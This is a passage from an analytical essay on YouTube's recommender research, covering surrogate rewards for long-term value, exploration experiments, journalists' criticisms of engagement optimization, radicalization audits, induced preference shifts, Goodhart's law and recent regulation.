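Wang and colleagues, again with Chi as the second-to-last author, took more frequent visits as the sign of a better long-term experience on YouTube, which a survey about a single video can't measure. Of the two million occasional users they started with, only 2.3% had become frequent users five months later. An event that rare and slow makes a poor reward, so the researchers looked for a surrogate, an early signal that predicts the later outcome.

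The researchers divided 20 weeks of logs into two-week periods and tracked the range of topics people watched, how often they repeated an item, how much of each item they finished, and how soon they came back to different pages. They defined topics by sorting items into 10,000 clusters according to what people watched one after another. People who became frequent users came to watch a wider range of topics while concentrating more on a few favorites. Topics they returned to repeatedly rose from 15.3% to 46.9% of all the topics they watched.

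The researchers then trained a model to predict, from the first four weeks, which occasional users would become frequent. Given one user who did and one who didn't, it picked the right one about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Among people who had watched similar numbers of items, this fell to between 57% and 63%. These results may be respectable for a forecast five months ahead, but they leave a lot unexplained. The diversity of topics and the time between visits to the home page were consistently among the most useful signals.

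They measured diversity by entropy:

D = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of a person's viewing that goes to topic *i*. D is zero if everything is on one topic and grows as viewing spreads out. The reward for a video became

R = R₀ × exp[5(D_after − D_before)]

where R₀ is the original reward. If someone has watched nine plumbing videos and then watches one about cooking, D rises from 0 to about 0.33 and the multiplier is about 5. A further plumbing video would lower D slightly, for a multiplier of about 0.9. This rewards only half of the pattern in the logs, because the people who became frequent users had also developed favorites.

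The second reward was simpler. If a person watched a recommended item and returned to the home page within a set time for another substantial viewing, the item's reward was multiplied by 11.

Both changes worked in live experiments, by the team's measures. The diversity reward increased overall enjoyment and a proxy for long-term visiting, and the gains grew as the experiment went on. The home page reward increased the number of satisfied viewings and also increased visits, mainly among occasional users. The diversity result is more informative, because the home page system was rewarded for bringing people back soon, so using return visits to show that it worked is nearly circular.

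Wang and colleagues "imagine" that people return more often as their experience improves. That is reasonable, but it is less safe to infer a better experience from more visits, because people also return out of habit or boredom.

A second difficulty applies to any surrogate. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023), a study of experiments at Netflix, gives the standard condition that a change must affect the long-term outcome only through the early signals. Curious people may watch varied videos and also return often. Recommending varied videos to an incurious person would raise the entropy without making them curious, and the old correlation would no longer hold. Wang and colleagues argue that a signal that predicts well across many resampled groups of users is more likely to be a cause, but curiosity would produce the same correlation in every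 group. Their live experiments are much stronger evidence, at least for the period they covered.

An imperfect surrogate can still be worth using. The Netflix researchers concluded that, under fairly reasonable assumptions, the benefit of running more tests on a short cycle outweighs the greater reliability of measuring long-term effects directly. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a report on an industry workshop, says that "there is simply no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment". The two positions are fairly compatible, because even a few long experiments let a company check the surrogate it uses for everything else.

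At Spotify, Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025) used both early signals and the final outcome to recommend new podcasts that people would keep listening to for 60 days. The model in *Impatient Bandits* starts with an uncertain estimate of each show's 60-day result and updates it as more listening data arrives, using over 50 signals. Because the model tracks its uncertainty, a promising first week isn't conclusive. The method beat the alternative in a live experiment and is now in use, although the 60-day outcome is itself a measure of engagement.

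### New interests and new videos

Exploration means recommending items the system is unsure about. Ordinary metrics tend to undervalue it because bad guesses hurt immediately, while the benefits come later. In *Values of User Exploration in Recommender Systems* (2021), Minmin Chen, Chi and their co-authors examined the benefits to users by measuring accuracy, diversity, novelty and serendipity, meaning recommendations that are both unexpected and welcome. They identified serendipity as the quality that improved long-term experience. Their indicator of that experience was whether casual users became core users, which, like return visits, can reflect habit rather than satisfaction.

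In *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2024), Su, Wang and colleagues, again including Chi, studied the pool of videos instead. A normal live experiment can't detect changes in the pool, because both groups of users draw on the same one. If exploration helps a new video find an audience in one group, the other group's recommender can show it too. So they split the videos as well as the users. For instance, 5% of users explore 5% of the videos, and their recommendations stay separate from everyone else's.

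The treatment group's system reserved some places on the platform for new and little-watched videos. Once a video had received a set number of positive interactions, it lost this help and had to compete normally. Su and colleagues then counted how many videos passed various thresholds without it:

| Further positive interactions | Period | Change in number of videos |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 days | +119.4% |
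| 1,000 | 7 days | +58.5% |
| 10,000 | 3 months | +48.2% |
| 1 million | 3 months | +51.0% |
| 10 million | 3 months | +53.8% |

The increase was about 50% even at 10 million, so exploration evidently found future hits as well as videos with small audiences. Creators in the treatment group also later made more videos that found an audience, which widened the gap over time.

Having more successful videos doesn't necessarily make viewers happier, so the team ran a second experiment to link the two. For four weeks they hid a random part of the pool from each user in the treatment groups and counted "satisfied daily active users", people whose predicted survey answers indicated that they had satisfying interactions that day. The count fell roughly linearly as they hid more videos, and the drop grew over time.

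The experiment shows that removing videos hurts. To conclude that exploration is valuable, the team has to make a large inference, that adding videos would help. A platform with billions of videos might already have more than enough, and Su and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit could level off.

A third experiment tested exploration directly on users. For six weeks, the ranker scored each video by drawing at random from a range of plausible values. The range was wider for videos whose scores were less certain, so unfamiliar videos sometimes ranked first. Positive interactions with new videos rose by 1.2% to 2.6%, depending on the videos' age, and the number of topics people responded to rose by 1.25%. The number of satisfied daily active users also increased. That increase is the best evidence that exploration helped viewers, but the measure depends on predicted survey responses and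 also rises when people open the app on more days.

Chi's more recent co-authored work uses language models to choose which new interests to explore. In *LLMs for User Interest Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (2024), Jianling Wang, Chi and their colleagues grouped videos into clusters of interests and fine-tuned a language model to propose a cluster that would be new to a given user. An ordinary recommender then chose videos from that cluster. A language model can link tap repair to woodworking even if the recommender has never tried the combination and so has no logs of it. Live experiments showed more exploration of new interests and greater overall enjoyment. A 2025 follow-up, *User Feedback Alignment for LLM-powered Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems*, added a second language model, trained on user feedback, to choose the best of many proposals. The team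 reported gains in "user satisfaction", which they measured by watch activity and the number of active users.

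## Do the criticisms of engagement optimization apply to this work?

Within months of publication, journalists criticized two YouTube systems whose papers Chi had co-authored. In June 2019, the New York Times ran Kevin Roose's front-page story "The Making of a YouTube Radical", about Caleb Cain, a college dropout who had watched more and more right-wing videos. Roose described the REINFORCE recommender as built to lengthen engagement, based on a conference talk that Minmin Chen, the first author of the REINFORCE paper, had given that February. According to WRAL TechWire's *Unraveling YouTube's 'rabbit hole' recommendation algorithm* (2019), the video of the talk had fewer than a thousand views, and Roose needed experts to explain it in plain language.

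Most of the attention went to Chen's remark that YouTube could "lead the users towards a different state" instead of recommending familiar content, which the New Statesman found sinister. In reinforcement learning, the state is only the system's summary of past viewing, and a single cooking video is enough to change it. The remark still isn't harmless, because the system uses this summary to predict what a person will watch next. A system that deliberately moves someone to a new state is trying to change what they watch, and perhaps what they like.

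YouTube officials denied to Roose that the algorithm steered people to more extreme content, a denial that Hmm Daily's *Shocking YouTube Defense Makes No Sense* (2019) ridiculed. A spokesman also said Reinforce was meant to reduce a bias toward popular videos, which fits the effect of off-policy correction in the paper. This doesn't contradict Roose, though, because the team's main metric was watch time, and a team can reduce popularity bias to increase watch time.

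Karl Higley, an engineer who works on recommenders, responded to the story by arguing that REINFORCE is a general algorithm and that recommenders explore in order to learn. Both points are right. REINFORCE is older than YouTube, and it can be used to maximize minutes watched, five-star ratings or chess wins, depending on the reward. But Higley did not address whether YouTube had chosen a good reward, or what the system does with what it learns by exploring.

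In September 2019, MIT Technology Review criticized the "watch next" ranker in *YouTube is experimenting with ways to make its algorithm even more addictive*. The article contrasted YouTube's public promises to limit extreme content with a Google paper that proposed more targeted recommendations to increase engagement. Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer, told the magazine that one change in the paper had increased watch time by 0.24%, which might be worth tens of millions of dollars.

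That change, the correction for a video's position on the page, was an odd one to single out, because by the article's own account, the system can push people away from what they want to watch without the correction. The paper's other main change, the "experts", raised the team's satisfaction metric by 3.07% and its engagement metric by only 0.45%. The article's point about the objective is stronger, since YouTube did judge the position correction by engagement.

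The two stories also raise opposite concerns. Roose worried that YouTube was leading people away from the familiar, while the concern in the MIT Technology Review story was that it was giving them more of the same. Optimizing for engagement could do either, depending on what keeps a particular person watching.

### Do the recommendations make people more extreme?

The newest audit is from June 2026, though its data are from fall 2020. Brown, Bisbee and colleagues (2026), in *Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Algorithmic Bias*, had 1,639 American users log in to their own accounts and start from one of 24 YouTube videos. Some clicked whichever recommendation interested them most. Others followed a fixed rule, such as always clicking the second one, so that their tastes couldn't affect the path. Republicans received somewhat more conservative recommendations than other people only when users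 chose for themselves. In both groups, YouTube kept recommending videos close in ideology to the current one. The recommendations narrowed and drifted toward moderately conservative content for everybody, but on average they did not become steadily more extreme.

Cases like Cain's can be lost in an average. In Brookings' *Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias*, the same team described an earlier analysis of 527 users who followed fixed rules for 20 steps. Fourteen of them, about 3%, ended up with recommendations that were both unusually narrow and more extreme than 95% of all recommendations in the study. The cutoff is relative, so some recommendations would lie beyond it even if YouTube recommended nothing extreme. Still, 3% of YouTube's audience is tens of millions of people, and the safety work that Chi co-authored was about this kind of minority.

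Few studies follow changes in people's views. Chandio and Nithyanand (2026), in *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics*, surveyed 1,100 Americans twice, a year apart. They compared the viewing of 52 people who had become much more willing to support illegal or violent action for their cause with that of 286 whose attitudes had changed less. The videos that the first group watched contained 6.8% more language expressing anger and 13% more expressing grievance. But that group's exposure to anger fell by 31% between the first quarter of the year and the last, whereas a rabbit hole should have increased it. The researchers had watch histories but no data on recommendations, so they can't say how people found these videos.

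*Men, algorithms and how YouTube shapes media consumption* (2026), by the extremism research group ISD, also found no rabbit holes. Its analysts trained three new accounts on cryptocurrency, Minecraft or male stand-up comedy, then recorded each account's home page every 15 minutes for two weeks. About half or more of the roughly 24,500 recommended videos matched the account's interest, and 3 to 8% were news and politics from across the spectrum. But the accounts clicked on nothing during those two weeks, so the study did not test the feedback loop that critics worry about most. In a 2024 ISD test of accounts that imitated teenagers and did engage with videos, YouTube recommended material on self-harm and suicide to some of them.

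Recommendations can also drift toward lighter material. *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts* (2025) followed chains of recommended short videos and found that they moved from political subjects to entertainment.

Older studies are more divided. According to UC Davis's summary, a 2023 audit with 100,000 automated accounts found that right-leaning users often received videos from channels promoting extremism or conspiracy theories. Reason (2022) reported on a study of 1,181 people in which viewers of extremist channels were mostly a small group who already had high racial and gender resentment. They typically subscribed to the channels, and YouTube rarely recommended such videos to anyone who didn't. The earlier *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, by Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues, analyzed 330,925 videos on 349 channels and found commenters moving from milder channels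 to more extreme ones, but the comments can't show whether recommendations caused the move.

These findings are fairly strong evidence against the claim that YouTube's recommender radicalizes most of its users. They are weaker evidence about the system Roose described, because most of these researchers collected their data after YouTube announced in January 2019 that it would recommend less borderline content. The audits also mostly measure ideology. A recommender could be politically harmless and still waste people's time, which is a more direct challenge to Chi's talk of positive experiences.

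### Longer sessions that leave people worse off

Zeynep Tufekci's Scientific American column on YouTube's rabbit holes, *YouTube's Recommendation Algorithm Has a Dark Side*, opens with a video that helped her deal with a beeping smoke alarm at three in the morning. A viewer can watch a useful video like that and then spend an hour following recommendations in the same visit, and total watch time includes both.

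Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan modeled this in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022). In their model, a user has an impulsive self, which consumes the next item if it is tempting enough, and a reflective self, which weighs the item against other uses of the time. They assume the platform wants to make users happy but can observe only their engagement.

A stripped-down version shows how it goes wrong. Suppose the tap repair video is worth 3 to a viewer, anything after it is worth 0, and each video costs 1, the value of whatever else the person would be doing. After each video the impulsive self starts another with probability *p*. Otherwise the reflective self takes over and closes the app. The average visit lasts 1/(1 − *p*) videos and has a net value of 3 − 1/(1 − *p*):

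| Probability *p* of another video on impulse | Videos per visit | Net value to the viewer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 4 | −1 |

If the platform makes its suggestions more tempting and *p* rises from 0.2 to 0.6, sessions double in length and the viewer loses more than two-thirds of the benefit. In the last row, the reflective self would stop opening the app. Kleinberg and his co-authors point out that engagement can climb steadily until people suddenly quit.

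This is a serious problem for using return visits as a signal, as Wang and colleagues did. At *p* = 0.6, a visit is still better than no visit, so the viewer with the dripping tap comes back the next time something breaks, just as they would at *p* = 0.2. The harm would show up in retention only after *p* passed two-thirds, when a visit became worse than no visit.

Predicted survey answers do better. If people would give the extra videos two stars, the reward of Christakopoulou and colleagues sets their value to zero, so the recommender gains nothing by suggesting them. This is the best reply in Chi's co-authored work to the engagement argument. But suppose each extra video is worth 0.8 instead of 0. Viewers might well give it four stars even though they lose 0.2 every time, because they are asked whether the video was good, not whether it was better than going to bed.

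In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (2021), Smitha Milli, Luca Belli and Moritz Hardt ask designers to say what they mean by value before choosing any data. They treat value as a hidden quantity and infer it from many behaviors at once, using one whose meaning is fairly clear as an anchor. On Twitter, the anchor was pressing the "see less often" button, since a person who does so almost certainly didn't value the tweet. Google's surveys serve a similar purpose, but Milli and her co-authors also check whether the inferred number matches the stated idea of value, and revise it if it doesn't.

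Chi largely concedes the general criticism of engagement optimization. He says that objectives are hard or impossible to summarize in a loss function, so he can't also think that watch time summarizes them. He doesn't say which measure of value he would trust instead.

### Rewarding a change in the user

Chi's longer horizon carries a different danger, because it can reward a system for changing a viewer's tastes. Suppose a woodworking video always earns a reward of 5. A video about a celebrity feud earns only 3 the first three times, but by then the viewer is hooked, and every later one earns 10. A system that optimizes only for the next video always picks woodworking. Woodworking also earns more over four videos, 20 to 19, but the feuds earn more over five, 29 to 25, and over ten, 79 to 50.

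Micah Carroll, Anca Dragan, Stuart Russell and Dylan Hadfield-Menell examine this incentive in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). They propose that, before releasing a recommender, engineers use past data to predict how it would change people's preferences, judge whether the changes are acceptable, and penalize those that aren't. One way they judge a change is to compare it with how preferences would have developed without the system's interference. In simulations, recommenders trained with such a penalty avoided manipulation and still produced engagement.

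The YouTube system had a weaker version of the incentive. Its window of 4 to 10 hours was long enough to cover five short videos, but too short to cover a change of taste that takes months. Chen and colleagues also dropped the state factor, which made the method worse at what Chi wants but probably safer. Some of the incentive remained, because the system credited each video with whatever users watched afterward. If feud videos came before long sessions in the old logs, training would favor them.

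Chi accepts that the system changes people when he says recommenders bear responsibility for "shaping the user experience." His co-authored simulations with users who have no tastes are one way to carry out Carroll's first step. The published work doesn't cover the second step of deciding which changes are acceptable, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge.

Some of Chi's other projects, such as the diversity reward and the language-model work, deliberately try to change users by widening their interests. Most people would probably be glad to discover woodworking, but a penalty on every unnatural shift would rule out that new interest as well as one in celebrity feuds. It also isn't obvious what someone's "natural" tastes would be on a site where an algorithm has always chosen the home page. Carroll and his co-authors have identified a real incentive, but their remedy needs a judgment about good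 and bad influence that no simulation can provide.

### Goodhart's law, and who chooses the metric

Goodhart's law, in its popular form, is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. For example, YouTube replaced views with watch time in its recommendations in 2012 because views rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails, but watch time then rewarded padding.

Predicted satisfaction can fail in the same way even if nobody tries to cheat. Take 1,000 videos that would each satisfy exactly half of their viewers, and suppose the model's predictions have a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. About six of the videos will have a predicted satisfaction above 0.75, the threshold in Google's reward, and the top one will typically be near 0.82. A recommender that picks the highest predictions will pick the videos the model overestimates most. The problem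 gets worse with millions of videos to choose from.

Creators also adapt. Chandio and Nithyanand found that what channels produce mostly drives what people watch, but that among people who became more extreme, the audience's anger also influenced what channels made. If YouTube rewarded predicted five-star answers, some creators would surely learn which kinds of videos get those predictions.

Chi in effect accepts Goodhart's law when he claims that recommenders are wicked problems with "no stopping points". His co-authored work also includes a partial defense against it: monitoring signals that the model isn't trained on, as the survey team did with likes and dismissals. This defense works only while engineers leave those signals out of the objective.

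None of the methods deals with the fact that Google chooses the metric. Google sells advertising, so it has a reason to prefer measures that rise with watch time, and users can't inspect the reward formula because the papers don't publish it. Good intentions would presumably help, but the model by Kleinberg and his co-authors suggests they wouldn't be enough.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's 2025 report on recommender design proposes ways to move some of this choice outside the company. It recommends that platforms disclose the signals their recommenders use, the weights on those signals, and the metrics they use to judge success. It also calls for users to have a real choice of recommender, with defaults for minors that serve long-term value, and for companies to keep some users out of design changes for long periods, compare them with everyone else, and publish the results.

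The institute defines long-term user value by people's deliberate, forward-looking preferences, or roughly what the reflective self would choose. Each measure in the Google papers could rise without any gain by that standard:

| Google's measure | How it could rise without long-term value |
|---|---|
| Watching time over several days | People watch padded videos to the end |
| Predicted survey answers | Each video is pleasant, but the evening is gone |
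| More frequent visits | Opening the app becomes a habit |
| Satisfied daily active users | People open the app on more days and like something each time |

The survey measure comes closest, since people at least give a judgment. Asking them about the past month, such as whether the time was well spent, would come closer still. The institute's comparisons would also run much longer than the tests by Christakopoulou and colleagues, which lasted little more than a month.

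Courts and legislators have so far paid more attention to harm and personalization than to the objectives recommenders optimize. A Los Angeles jury found in March 2026 that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young user, as Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reported, but the case doesn't settle what a recommender should maximize. A judge later refused to overturn the $6 million verdict, and YouTube appealed in July.

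A California law, SB 976, regulates recommenders directly, and in August 2026 a federal court in San Jose declined to block it while companies challenge it. According to Techdirt, whose editor Mike Masnick strongly opposes the law, it treats practically any personalized recommender as an "addictive feed", requires a parent's consent before children can use one, and limits children's use to an hour a day by default. On that reading, the law applies the same rules to a recommender trained on survey answers as to one trained on minutes watched, so it gives YouTube no reason to prefer the kind of objective Chi argues for.
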